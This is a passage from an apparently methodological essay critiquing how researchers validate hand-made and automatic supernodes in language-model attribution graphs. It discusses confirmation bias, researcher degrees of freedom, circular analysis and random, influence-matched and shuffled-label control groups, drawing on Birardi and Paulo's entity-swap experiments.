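Wason described his participants as seeking confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, offered a different explanation. They argued that people use a positive test strategy, which means testing cases where they expect to find the property in question. This is not the same as avoiding refutation, because a positive test can fail. Whether it can fail depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth:

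- If the hypothesis is too narrow, positive tests never refute it. This is Wason's task, and it is the case of a group named "Texas" that represents southern states.
- If the hypothesis is too broad, only positive tests can refute it. If the "Texas" features really represent where Dallas is, a prompt about Houston will expose the error and a prompt about Miami will not.
- If the hypothesis and the truth partly overlap, either kind of test can refute it. If the features represent large southern cities, the researcher could find out from a small town in Texas or from Miami.

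Klayman and Ha then worked out which kind of test is more likely to expose an error when the tester doesn't know which case applies. Let h be the share of all cases that the hypothesis covers and t the share that really have the property. Let z⁺ be the chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis, and z⁻ the chance that a negative test does. The two are related by

z⁺ = 1 − t/h + z⁻ · (1 − h)/h.

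If the hypothesis covers about the right number of cases, then h = t and the equation becomes

z⁺ = z⁻ · (1 − t)/t.

So positive tests are more likely to expose an error whenever the property is present in less than half of all cases. For example, suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts concern Texas, and that a supernode labeled "Texas" affects the answer on 100 prompts, only 50 of which concern Texas. Testing a randomly chosen Texas prompt exposes the error half the time, while testing one about anything else exposes it 50 times in 9,900, or about 0.5 percent of the time.

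This is a good defence of testing "Texas" on more Texan cities. Most labels describe a small part of what people write about, so random prompts from outside that part would waste effort. But this assumes that the label covers about the right number of cases, and a supernode's label may not. The "Michael Jordan" group includes features for other celebrities, so its name is too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues also say that their interpretations are typically much too coarse to describe features' precise activity, which suggests that many names are too broad. Researchers therefore need both positive and negative tests. The negative tests don't have to be random, and a prompt about Miami is a much better choice than one about cooking.

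A later version of Wason's task suggests why rival names help. In a 1980 experiment that Klayman and Ha describe, Tweney and colleagues called the triples that fit the rule DAX and all the others MED. Participants did much better, although they used even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for positive examples of each. Similarly, a researcher who seriously considers the name "southern states" has an obvious reason to try Miami.

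A list of positive tests doesn't prove that a researcher was biased. Nickerson reports Wetherick's 1962 objection to Wason's task. Someone who proposes 3, 5, 7 may want to confirm "increasing by 2" or rule out "even numbers", and the triple doesn't show which. Likewise, the prompts in a published study don't show what the researchers hoped to learn from them.

### The choices in a supernode study

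A researcher makes at least ten choices between picking a prompt and publishing a diagram. Ameisen and colleagues describe most of theirs, so their paper shows where expectation could have influenced the work, but it doesn't show that this happened.

1. **The prompt and the model.** The team picked case studies in which attention does not do the interesting part of the work, and reports many other cases in which this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless". For the addition study, it showed Claude 3.5 Haiku and not the 18-layer model because the patterns were clearer. An appendix compares the two.
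2. **The pruning threshold.** The team calls its thresholds arbitrary and says it set them by hand to keep graphs manageable. For one acronym prompt, a threshold of 0.7 leaves 27 nodes, the default of 0.8 leaves 55, 0.9 leaves 137 and 0.95 leaves 236. A feature that the algorithm prunes can't join a supernode. Expectation has little room here if researchers keep the default for every graph.
3. **The examples read.** A label depends on which snippets of text the researcher sees. The team had trouble telling whether some addition features responded to only a few inputs or merely seemed to because those inputs were common in the dataset.
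4. **The features admitted or left out.** There are almost 29 million ways to choose six nodes from 55. Most would make no sense, but there are often borderline cases, such as the "Michael Jordan" feature that responds more strongly to "synergy".
5. **The grouping rule.** Someone who expects the model to represent individual states may separate Texas from its neighbours, while someone who expects it to represent regions may merge them.
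6. **The label.** A vague name is hard to refute. Almost any result on the Dallas prompt would fit a supernode named "geography".
7. **The expected effects.** In the acronym study, the team outlined in orange the groups in which it would expect a change. This lets readers compare the prediction with the result, although an outline in a finished figure can't establish that the prediction came first. If a prediction gives only a direction, a drop of 5 percent and a drop of 95 percent both count as successes.
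8. **The steering factor.** Researchers can settle it in advance or adjust it after a first result.
9. **The layers.** The same goes for the range of layers in constrained patching.
10. **The results shown.** A main diagram has room for only some of the interventions. The team's appendix shows the effect of suppressing every supernode in the acronym study and more of the supernodes for the addition prompt, so readers can check part of the selection.

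If a researcher settles the first seven choices before running any intervention, an expectation can shape what the intervention tests, but a wrong account can still fail. The risk of confirmation bias is greater when the researcher makes a choice after seeing an effect. This applies to the steering factor, the layers, and any earlier choice that the researcher revisits. For example, if a test fails and the researcher removes two features from the group and repeats the test on the same prompt, the second result is weaker evidence than it looks.

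A researcher with three pruning thresholds, four steering factors and ten ranges of layers to choose from could also test one idea in 120 ways, even without changing the members of the group. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* uses the phrase "vibration of the effect" for how much a result changes with arbitrary choices like these. It warns that an effect that varies a lot is easy to push over a threshold for success. If the effect stays about the same in all 120 analyses, it doesn't depend on which one the researcher reports.

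### Choosing the layers and the steering factor

In the acronym study, Ameisen and colleagues separately chose, for each supernode, the range of layers that most suppressed the logit of "DAG". They state this with the results, and they note in their list of limitations that they typically sweep over layers and use the one with the maximum effect.

The range of layers may need to vary between groups because their features are at different depths, so the best end layer differs. A range that ends too early misses part of a CLT feature's contribution, and one that ends too late fixes the outputs of layers that should be free to respond. The team says it is hard to measure a feature's entire effect with this method, and the largest effect in a sweep may be the closest available estimate.

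But the largest effect is not a typical one. Suppose five ranges change the logit by −0.3, −0.9, −1.4, −0.6 and +0.2. The researcher reports −1.4, although the average is −0.6 and one range makes the answer more likely. The rule also selects only for suppression, the direction the diagram predicts, so it would never pick a range with a large effect in the opposite direction.

In the acronym study, the team picked the range by its effect on the output, then recorded how the other supernodes changed in that range. The effect on the output is therefore the largest of several, but the effects on the other supernodes were not directly selected for size. The selection may still inflate them indirectly, because a range that strongly suppresses "DAG" will often do so by suppressing "say DAG". The changes in the intermediate supernodes are thus somewhat better evidence than the size of the change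 in the output.

When the team tested the influence of one feature on another, it used the same rule to set the range for every feature. The team calls that range arbitrary too, but the rule prevented it from picking the range that gave the best agreement for each feature.

The team describes its choice of steering factors as "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". When it added a feature that was not active on the prompt, it often had to set the activation much higher than normal. If the interventions capture only part of each mechanism, as the team suspects, a larger change compensates for the missing part. But a stronger push can also produce effects that the feature never has at normal strength, and the team can't tell from a change in the output alone which explanation is right.

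The "say _A" group had only a weak effect at a factor of −1 and needed a factor of −5. The team gives two good reasons for the weak result: the group has only one feature, and it acts on the output through "say DA_". But if researchers raise the factor only when an expected effect is missing, they treat the two kinds of prediction unequally. They test for a predicted effect at −1, −2 and −5 if necessary, but test a predicted absence of an effect only at −1, where the prediction is more likely to pass.

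Readers can examine these problems because the team disclosed what it did. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* similarly commends Höfel and Jacobsen for disclosing that they chose their time windows after inspecting the data. It notes that such choices often stretch over months, as researchers alternate between preliminary plots and preliminary tests until they lose track of which came first. The same confusion can easily arise in work on attribution graphs, since the interface lets a researcher regroup features in seconds and the library makes another intervention easy to run.

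### The best of several tries

Under simple assumptions, we can calculate the effect of choosing the best setting. Suppose a group passes a test if the probability of "Austin" falls by a certain amount, and 5 percent of irrelevant groups would pass at any one setting. The 5 percent is the chance that a group drawn at random from comparable features, with no connection to Texas, would pass. It does not come from measurement noise, because a fixed model gives the same probabilities every time it processes the same prompt.

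A researcher who tries m settings and reports the best one will see a success if at least one setting passes. If the tries are independent, an irrelevant group fails all of them with probability 0.95^m, so the chance of a success is

1 − 0.95^m.

The table also gives the result if 30 percent of irrelevant groups pass each time, which might happen if the steering factor is large enough to disrupt the model.

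| Settings tried | 5 percent pass each time | 30 percent pass each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 5 | 23% | 83% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% |
| 20 | 64% | More than 99% |

The tries are not independent. Layer ranges 1 to 9 and 1 to 10 share nine layers, so they will usually give similar results. If all 20 settings always gave the same result, the chance of at least one pass would stay at 5 percent. If they behaved like four independent settings, it would be about 19 percent. Correlation can also raise the chance above the figure for independent tries. If no two settings ever passed together, because each suited a different kind of group, ten settings would give a 50 percent chance, compared with 40 percent for ten independent ones.

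Calculating the right figure for a published intervention requires knowing the number of settings, how often irrelevant groups pass, and how strongly results are correlated across settings. A simpler approach is to give control groups the same number of tries, as Birardi and Paulo did when they chose the best of several variants and searched for a better steering factor.

Trying many settings doesn't easily explain a whole diagram of large effects. If ten irrelevant supernodes each had a 40 percent chance of passing, and the results were independent, all ten would pass only about once in 10,000 attempts. A researcher also can't find a strong effect by trying many settings if none of them produces one. But researchers build supernodes from features to which the graph already attributes a large influence on the output, so each group is likely to pass from the start.

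### Whether the test is circular

A more basic objection is that researchers select features because they influence the answer in the graph, and then present the features' influence on the answer as a finding. Neuroscientists call a similar problem circular analysis or double dipping (Kriegeskorte et al., 2009).

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who measure neurons' firing rates before and after a manipulation and find no overall change. They then split the neurons by their initial rate and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones less so. This can happen even if the manipulation did nothing. Suppose every neuron fires ten times a second, and each measurement is off by a random amount. Neurons first measured at 7 will average about 10 the next time, and so will those first measured at 13. The first group seems to rise and the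 second seems to fall because splitting the neurons by the first measurement sorted them by its errors.

A supernode study on one prompt differs from this in two ways. First, the features have the same activations each time the model processes the prompt, so no feature can make the list through sampling noise. Second, selection and testing use different quantities. The graph's influence scores come from a linear approximation in the local replacement model, while the intervention makes a large change in the original model. The scores could be wrong because the CLT uses a different mechanism from the original model or because later layers compensate for the missing features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites such compensation, known as the hydra effect, as a reason removing a component can leave behaviour unchanged.

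The intervention therefore checks something that selection didn't guarantee. Picking the features with the highest scores tends to favour those whose influence the graph overstates, just as picking the most active neurons favours those with positive errors. Researchers who reuse the neural recording repeat the error, whereas intervening on the supernode can reveal the overstatement, because the original model may respond less than the graph predicted.

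Selecting from the data is not always circular. In another neuroscience paper, *Alpha/beta power decreases track the fidelity of stimulus-specific information*, the researchers used their own data to choose which brain regions to analyse. They argue that this would inflate their result only if the quantity they used for selection carried the same information as the quantity they then correlated with it, and they report moderate evidence that it did not. By the same reasoning, the risk of circularity differs between supernode tests. Features selected for their influence score on "Austin" are likely to pass a test of their effect on "Austin", because the score and the measured effect are closely related. The score is much less informative about what the features will do on a prompt about Miami, so a correct prediction there is stronger evidence.

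The choice of layers is closer to real double dipping, because the researcher picks the range with the largest effect on the output and then reports that effect. The number is still accurate for that range, since the model has no noise. It is misleading only if a reader takes it as typical or compares it with a control tested in just one range.

Sampling becomes a problem again when a claim extends beyond the prompt. Naming a group of features "Texas" implies that they will behave in a certain way on many prompts, but the researcher picked them using only one. Some may have scored highly because of its wording, perhaps by responding to the phrase "the state containing". Their influence will probably be smaller on a question with different wording, for the same reason that the most active neurons in one recording tend to be less active in the next. A test on the original prompt can't detect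 this.

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes another kind of circularity, in which researchers present existing knowledge as a new discovery. He estimates that this problem has affected more than 3,000 network neuroscience studies over a decade, and recommends testing each proposed discovery against a benchmark model that already includes the known facts. For supernodes, the earlier validation of influence scores already showed that features with high scores tend to influence the output, whatever they represent. If intervening on a "Texas" group has no more effect than intervening on other groups with equally high scores, the result confirms the scores again but adds no evidence that the group represents Texas.

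### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Some parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so a few passed by chance, just as one of 20 settings might.

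The paper uses "dead salmon" to describe any case where a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its example is the language model BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for signs of whether each review was positive or negative. Several components of its activity correlated with the answer at the usual 5 percent level, and a simple classifier trained on the activity did better than chance. They expect a correction for multiple tests to remove the correlations.

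The paper also cites cases that are harder to dismiss. In some studies, sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in random networks. In others, methods for finding circuits or testing causal abstractions produced explanations of random networks. None of these examples involves hand-made supernodes, so they don't establish how often a researcher would find a convincing supernode diagram in a random network. The sparse autoencoder result is still a warning for anyone who labels features by reading examples, because transcoders are trained in a similar way.

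The paper separates four ways an explanation can fail, and supernodes are open to all of them. Estimation error covers results that vary with settings or come from uncorrected multiple tests, such as the best result from 20 layer ranges. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly, as might happen when the important computation happens in attention, which the graph leaves out. Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth failure is a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, for example when a researcher measures how features affect "Austin" and concludes that they represent Texas.

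The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems, and it is also where expectation has the most influence. If "Texas" and "southern states" fit every result equally well, the researcher will probably choose the name that came to mind first. Trying fewer settings or removing noise would not help, because both names would still fit the cleaner results. The paper recommends testing the network with richer questions, such as a prompt about Miami, usually through more targeted interventions.

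### Evidence about people who trace circuits

No published study appears to have measured confirmation bias among people who trace circuits. The risk is inferred from experiments on other people and from the number of choices the method leaves open. In *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, Cinà, Fernandez-Llaneza and colleagues (2023) study a related case, methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. They argue that confirmation bias can lead users of these methods to false beliefs about the model. They propose a structured test of whether the scores match the concept a user has in mind, and try it on tables and images. Their work supports the concern that users read concepts into scores, but it does not measure how often this happens.

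Comparisons between human and automatic supernodes don't measure confirmation bias either. Patel and colleagues found that groups made by a language model scored as well on automated interpretability metrics as groups made by people. But a person and a language model could both expect to find Texas between Dallas and Austin, and both could produce a readable group with that name. Detecting the bias would require changing what annotators expect while keeping the graph the same, and seeing whether their groups change.

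The bias could be considerable, because the material is ambiguous, one person often makes every choice, and famous prompts such as the Dallas one come with a well-known answer. A researcher who has spent two hours annotating a graph has also usually taken a position on it. Nickerson concludes from the experimental evidence that people can become highly biased in how they treat evidence once they have taken a position, even if they were fair before.

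This research may not fully apply to circuit work. Wason's participants faced a puzzle designed to defeat positive tests, and they had no colleagues to suggest other rules. Circuit researchers know the material, can run a new prompt in seconds and often work in teams. Ameisen and colleagues published the mislabelled addition feature and the answer of 91 that didn't fit their account, so they disclosed at least some results that went against them. But such reports can include only the problems that a team noticed, so they would leave out a wrong label that passed every test the team thought of.

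## Comparison groups: random, high-influence and relabelled features

A large effect from intervening on a supernode is hard to interpret without knowing what effect the same intervention would have on other features. The model's answer might change after any disturbance of that size, or after a change to any features with high influence scores. Researchers can test these possibilities by repeating the intervention on a comparison group of features. How much they learn depends on what the group has in common with the supernode.

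### What each control rules out

A matched random control is a set of randomly chosen features, with the same number in each layer as the supernode being tested. If the researcher changes 40 features, ten of them in layer 5, the random set also has 40 features with ten in layer 5. If changing the supernode has a much larger effect than changing such random sets, the number of features and the layers they are in don't explain the difference.

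Random sets are easy to beat. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of how circuits vary with the inputs used to find them, compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets with the same number of edges. All 75 circuits rank at the 100th percentile. If every candidate beats the random sets, the control can't help a researcher choose between candidates. Supernodes also start with an advantage because most random sets contain few high-influence features.

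An influence-matched control removes this advantage. The researcher ranks all the features by influence and takes them from the top until their total reaches the total B of the set under test. The control contains the top K features, where K is the smallest number for which

influence(1) + influence(2) + … + influence(K) ≥ B.

Suppose a supernode has 20 features with an influence of 0.01 each, so its total influence, B, is 0.20. If the three highest-ranked features have influences of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, those three are enough for the control to reach that total. A control built from the highest-ranked features therefore usually can't match the supernode in both total influence and number of features.

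A shuffled-label control keeps the same features and names but reassigns the names among the features. Shuffling can change the result only if the names determine what is done to the features. For example, if a program amplifies every feature named "Texas", shuffling the names makes it amplify different features.

### Rule-based groups and entity swaps

Birardi and Paulo used all three controls on Gemma-2-2B with a public CLT. They ran 44,596 entity swaps on questions that take two steps to answer:

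- **US states:** the capital of the state that contains a given city (50 states, 2,450 swaps).
- **Books:** the author of the book in which a given character appears (10 characters, 90 swaps).
- **Products:** the founder of the company that makes a given product (12 products, 132 swaps).
- **Paintings:** the first name of the painter of a given picture (10 paintings, 90 swaps).

Each swap has a source, such as Ohio, and a target, such as Texas. Fifty states give 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs.

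They built the supernodes with a program instead of by hand. It works in five steps:

1. It keeps the features that together account for 95 percent of the influence in a graph, usually 200 to 700 of them.
2. A language model lists the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five short probe prompts about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin".
3. The program measures each feature's activation at every token of every probe.
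4. Fixed rules give each feature one of four roles. It may detect one particular word, respond to several related words, respond diffusely to a relationship, or promote a word that is about to come.
5. Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode. The program leaves out features whose role or name varies too much between probes.

One feature shows why the probes help. On the Dallas prompt it was most active on "is", so it looked like a detector for that word. On the probes it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", always shortly before the word "capital", and the program named it "Say (capital)".

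A reader can trace every assignment to a threshold, which is not possible with a researcher's judgement. Researchers' expectations can still influence the assignments through the list of concepts and the thresholds, which Birardi and Paulo adjusted on pilot circuits and then froze. They also developed the method on the state capitals, so the other three domains are a better test of whether it works on new material.

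To swap Ohio for Texas, the software applies a factor of −2 to the features in the Ohio groups and 20 to those in the Texas groups. Freezing attention partly guarantees some effects, but here attention can change, so a swap's success isn't guaranteed in that way. If the swap fails at 20, the software tries factors from 0.1 upwards, then searches more finely around the point where the output starts to change sharply.

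The groups belong to three fields: the input (the city), the intermediate step (the state) and the answer (the capital). The software can swap one, two or all three fields, which makes seven combinations. A swap counts as a hit if the target answer appears in the text the model then writes. Each labelled set is compared with three random sets, drawn from features outside all the concept supernodes, and with an influence-matched set.

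| Domain | Labelled sets | Random sets | Influence-matched sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The influence-matched figures do not always cover the same swaps as the other figures. For paintings, they cover only 56 of the 90 pairs, and the labelled sets have a hit rate of 16.1 percent on those 56. For products, the detailed comparison lists 132 pairs and a labelled hit rate of 50.0 percent, but its counts, 45 hits for the labelled sets and one for the influence-matched sets, fit a total of 90 pairs. The gap for products is large whichever total is correct.

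Birardi and Paulo tested the differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where one method succeeds and the other fails. For books, there were 66 pairs where only the labelled set succeeded and none where only the influence-matched set did. If the two methods were equally good, a split that uneven would have a probability of about 3 in 10²⁰. That figure overstates the certainty, because the test assumes that the pairs are independent and all 90 come from the same ten characters. The state pairs aren't independent either, because some states, including Nevada, Maine and Vermont, almost never work as targets, whatever the source. The gap is still more than 70 percentage points, whatever the exact p-value.

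The evidence is weaker for paintings. The labelled set alone hit on eight pairs and the influence-matched set alone on three (p = 0.23). Birardi and Paulo write in the conference abstract of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that the labelled supernodes steer as predicted in every domain. That is generous for paintings, where more than four in five swaps failed, and their appendix treats the domain as weak support. One of the hits was a swap to Monet's *Water Lilies*, where "Claude" was already the model's third choice before the intervention.

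### What a successful swap says about the name

A swap in the state domain counts as a hit only if the model produces one particular capital out of fifty. The label "Southern states" would not predict Austin over Tallahassee, but a swap can't distinguish "Texas" from "where Dallas is", because both labels predict Austin.

Part of the success is also unsurprising. The answer field includes features that the program named "Say (Austin)" because they peak just before "Austin" in the probes. If amplifying them makes the model output "Austin", the result mostly confirms that they promote the word.

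Swapping the intermediate field, the state or the book, is the more interesting test. Swapping only the state groups succeeded 24.1 percent of the time, compared with 19.8 percent for only the capital groups. In the book domain, swapping only the book groups succeeded 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 10.0 percent for only the author groups. So the model often named the right author after a change to features that the program had associated with the book, without any direct change to the author's features. This is good evidence that the model works in two steps and that the names connect the features to the right book.

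Some failed swaps also suggest that a feature group's name may be inaccurate. When Birardi and Paulo swapped Vermont for Kansas, the model output Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka. They suggest that the "Kansas" features represent Kansas cities. When they swapped Windows for Oculus using only the company groups, the model output "Rift", the product's name, instead of the founder's. The "company" groups apparently represented products. These explanations came after the results, and testing each one would require a new prompt.

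### Why high-influence features do so badly

The influence-matched sets fail partly because they suit this task poorly. Graphs for different states share many features that do the same job in each, such as those for "capital" or for the structure of the question. In the state domain, these shared features carry about 53 percent of a graph's influence on average. In the late layers, where the model selects an answer, the figure is 16 percent.

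A set chosen for influence therefore contains many features that are just as relevant to Ohio as to Texas. Amplifying them may help the model name a capital, but does little to make it name Austin. Birardi and Paulo point out that the labelled sets also had substantially more features than the influence-matched sets. They suggest that low-influence features may be necessary for the answer, or that the highest-influence features may be less informative about which answer to give, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

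No control in the study matches the labelled set in both number of features and influence. A random set of the same size probably has too little influence, and an influence-matched set has too few features. The results therefore rule out feature count alone and influence alone as explanations for the labelled sets' success, but not the two combined. Comparing the labelled set with many sets drawn to match it in number, depth and total influence would test that combination.

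Another useful comparison group would be a set of features active on the target prompt but inactive on the source prompt. Such a set would be specific to Texas without anyone having to assign names or roles or run probe prompts. If it redirected the model as often as the labelled sets do, their advantage would come from the difference in activation between the prompts, and the grouping would add little.

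*DifFRACT* comes closer to this kind of control in an experiment on overriding an image generator's tendency to give an object its usual colour. It compares features chosen from the attribution graph with the same number chosen because they are active together with the target feature. The graph-chosen features destroyed the object less often than the co-active ones, and they corrected the colour more often than the target feature alone. Co-active features are a stronger comparison than random ones because they at least share a context with the target.

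### The hand-made Dallas groups

The public Dallas subgraph is the only hand-made grouping available for comparison among the state graphs. Birardi and Paulo used Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source, and varied which Dallas features they amplified.

| Dallas features amplified | States redirected to Austin (of 49) | Features amplified per run | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
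| Automatic groups | 40 | 96.5 | 0.067 |
| Hand-made groups | 38 | 4.0 | 0.014 |
| Top 10 by influence | 3 | 10 | 0.051 |
| Top 21 by influence | 3 | 21 | 0.073 |
| Top 100 by influence | 6 | 100 | 0.146 |
| Top 200 by influence | 1 | 200 | 0.197 |
| Hand-made groups, labels shuffled | 0 | 3.4 | 0.004 |

A difference of two states is too small to rank the automatic groups above the hand-made ones. The hand-made groups did about as well with four features per run as the automatic ones did with almost a hundred, and they usually worked at a lower steering factor. The people who made them evidently picked features that matter for "Austin". This is the study's most direct evidence that hand-made supernodes can beat a control.

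The test also depends on automatically selected groups, however. The source-side features always came from the automatic method, averaging about 1,250 per state, because nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs. These automatic groups were responsible for removing the original answer in every row of the table. The 38 successes show what the hand-made groups can add after that removal.

The comparison with the high-influence sets is also uneven, because the automatic and hand-made groups could each use the best of seven field combinations, while each high-influence set had only one. In an earlier run, the high-influence features inherited the automatic labels, so they could use field combinations too. The top 21 features redirected 63 percent of the states, the top 100 redirected 69 percent, and the top 200 redirected 82 percent, matching the automatic groups. With a single combination, the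 figures were 6, 12 and 2 percent.

Birardi and Paulo consider the earlier run unfair because it gave the control the benefit of the labels. That is true, but the later run removed both the labels and the extra attempts, and either loss could explain the drop. A fairer control would split the high-influence features into unlabelled subsets of similar sizes and try seven of them as well.

About 90 percent of the top 21 Dallas features were already in the automatic supernodes. The earlier and later runs therefore used mostly the same features, and the difference came from being able to amplify some and leave out others. Unless the extra attempts explain the difference, sorting the features mattered more here than finding them.

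The labelled runs may also have often disturbed the model less than the high-influence runs. In a labelled run, the chosen field normally determines which source features to suppress as well as which target features to amplify, whereas the high-influence runs always suppressed the full source groups.

### Shuffling the labels properly

None of the 49 swaps worked after Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels of the hand-made groups. The software uses the labels to find the features for each field, so after the shuffle, asking for the state field could bring up features that had been in the "capital" group. The total influence of the amplified features fell to less than a third of what it had been, and their average number fell from 4.0 to 3.4, so the failed swaps don't by themselves show that the original labels were right.

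The result therefore supports the division of the features into fields, but not the name "Texas" over "where Dallas is".

A shuffled-label control is more useful when researchers shuffle the labels before forming the groups. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) used this approach in a study of whether models' explanations draw on what caused their answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction in the model's activations that represents which option the sentence named, and intervened on it while the model explained its answer.

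In the model with the largest effect, the direction predicted the named option with an R² of 0.95. Intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random control direction with matched geometry in all three repetitions. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels in the data and fitted a new direction with the same procedure, that direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. So most of the effect didn't depend on which option the sentence had named.

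For supernodes, the equivalent test would scramble which probe prompts belong to which state, rerun the grouping program and use the resulting groups for the swaps. These groups would come from the same features and rules, but their names would carry no information about the states. If they redirected the model nearly as often as the original groups did, the names would explain little of the original groups' success. Hand-made groups are harder to test this way, because a person would notice that a graph full of features for Austin is titled "Ohio".

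Eftekharizadeh also recommends measuring how much each intervention changes the model's activations, since two interventions with the same nominal strength can change them by different amounts. This check would have been useful for the shuffled Dallas groups.

### Why a drop in the answer is weak evidence

So far, the labelled sets have had higher hit rates. The results are very different if we measure how often the original answer disappears, as many supernode tests do.

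With all three fields swapped, the labelled sets removed the original answer in 64 percent of book swaps, 64 percent of product swaps and 38 percent of painting swaps. The random sets, whose features have no known connection to the question, removed it more often, in 88, 87 and 74 percent of swaps. The labelled sets removed it more often only for the states, in 93 percent of swaps compared with 83 percent for the random sets.

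Birardi and Paulo explain that almost any large disturbance can displace an answer, but producing a particular new answer requires features that carry information about it. A researcher who suppresses a group of features called "Texas" and sees "Austin" become less likely can't assume that suppressing another group would have had a smaller effect. The researcher needs to compare the drop with those from suppressing other groups of the same size at the same strength.

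The swaps changed many features at once, between 130 and 282 in ten state pairs that Birardi and Paulo list, and they also amplified some features in the random sets by a factor of up to 20. That amplification may have caused much of the damage. Setting six random features to 0 would probably have a much smaller effect, so the results don't show that random features would usually match a supernode in an ordinary suppression test. They are most relevant to tests with large groups or large steering factors, such as those where Ameisen and colleagues needed a factor of −5 to get a clear effect.

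Tests are less exposed to the problem if they also check which groups stay unaffected, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "say a capital". A replacement answer also helps, but only if the researcher predicted it. Of the labelled swaps with all three fields in the state domain, about 63 percent removed the original capital without producing the new one.

Other measures that look specific can also fail to separate labelled sets from random ones. For the states, Birardi and Paulo counted the swaps in which, at the first new token, the target's score rose, the source's score fell and the target overtook the source. These made up 8.9 percent of swaps with the default labelled sets and 15.3 percent with the random sets. The random sets benefited from the search over steering factors, and choosing the best field combination raised the labelled figure to 34.9 percent. A chart of one such swap with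 a random set would not show that the features were random.

### Choosing the best combination afterwards

The 72.8 percent for the states comes from picking the most successful field combination separately for each pair, after seeing the results. This table breaks down the gain.

| Domain | All three fields | Best single combination | Best combination for each pair | After searching for a better steering factor |
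|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 31.5% | 43.6% | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| Books | 5.6% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Products | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Paintings | 3.3% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% |

The first column is closest to what a researcher could expect after choosing the default in advance. The second uses one combination for every pair in a domain, but that combination is still chosen based on the results. The chosen combination was state and capital for the states, book and author for the books, company and founder for the products, and the first name alone for the paintings. The third column counts a pair as a success if any of the seven combinations works for it, which is useful to know but is not a success rate for predictions. For the states, choosing a combination separately for each pair raised the result 26 points above that of the best single combination.

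The random sets also got several attempts, but fewer, as their figure is the best of three sets, each with a search for a better steering factor. If at least one of three random sets succeeds 0.7 percent of the time, at least one of seven independent sets would succeed about 1.6 percent of the time. The same calculation gives about 17 percent for products and 2.5 percent for paintings. These are all well below the labelled figures, so the extra attempts can't explain the gap.

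The 0.7 percent hit rate for the best of three random sets may be too low. A separate table gives 4.6 percent for single random sets in the state domain at the default factor, and the best of three can't do worse on average than a single set if the scoring is the same. The two figures may come from different versions of the scoring rule. Even at 4.6 percent per attempt, the chance that at least one of seven independent attempts succeeds would be only about 28 percent, compared with 72.8 percent for the labelled sets.

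The sizes of the sets are a more serious concern. The random sets match the size of the labelled set with all three fields, but most successful swaps used fewer fields. Only about 15 percent of the successful state swaps used all three. In the book domain, adding the character's features to those for the book and author cut the hit rate from 66.7 to 5.6 percent. A random set of the larger size may also do worse because it disturbs the model too much. When both sides use all three fields and the default factor, the labelled sets succeed about 6 percent of the time for books and 4 percent for paintings, against 0 for the random sets. Those gaps amount to a handful of swaps. For states and products, the default comparison still clearly favours the labelled sets.

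### Measures that fail on a second domain

Birardi and Paulo found that one measure, which they called target recovery, seemed to identify good labels very well. The target answer recovers if its score rises above its normal level at any point in the generated text. They applied the measure to state swaps in which both answers' scores fell at first but the target overtook the source. The target recovered in 92 percent of those swaps with labelled sets and in 29 percent with random sets.

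They then ran the test on the books, where target recovery was 92 percent for the labelled sets and 89 percent for the random sets. They think the random sets scored this high because the book domain has few possible answers, each with distinctive features, so almost any strong disturbance will raise the target's score at some point. They now use target recovery only as a supporting measure and rely more on the size of the target's lead over the next-best answer.

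If the experiments had covered only the states, the gap of 63 points would have looked like strong support for the labels. The controls were the same in both domains, so a good control group in one domain doesn't guarantee that a measure will work in another. A researcher who studies a single case, such as one Dallas graph, can't notice this.

The scoring rule for hits also changed during the study. At first, the output had to begin with the first piece of the target answer. Birardi and Paulo read the outputs that failed this test and judged that most were correct redirections with a delay or a different spelling. They then loosened the rule to also accept any significant word of the answer anywhere in the output. As written, the new rule would count "Oklahoma" as a hit for Oklahoma City, even if the output referred only to the state.

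They apply the same rule to every condition, so it doesn't favour the labelled sets in any obvious way. But the choice of which failures to read could matter, because if they mostly read labelled swaps, they would have fixed the kinds of near miss that labelled sets produce and left the others.

### Readable features in random networks

None of these controls tests the features themselves. Another kind of control tests whether features that seem meaningful would also appear in a network that has learned nothing.

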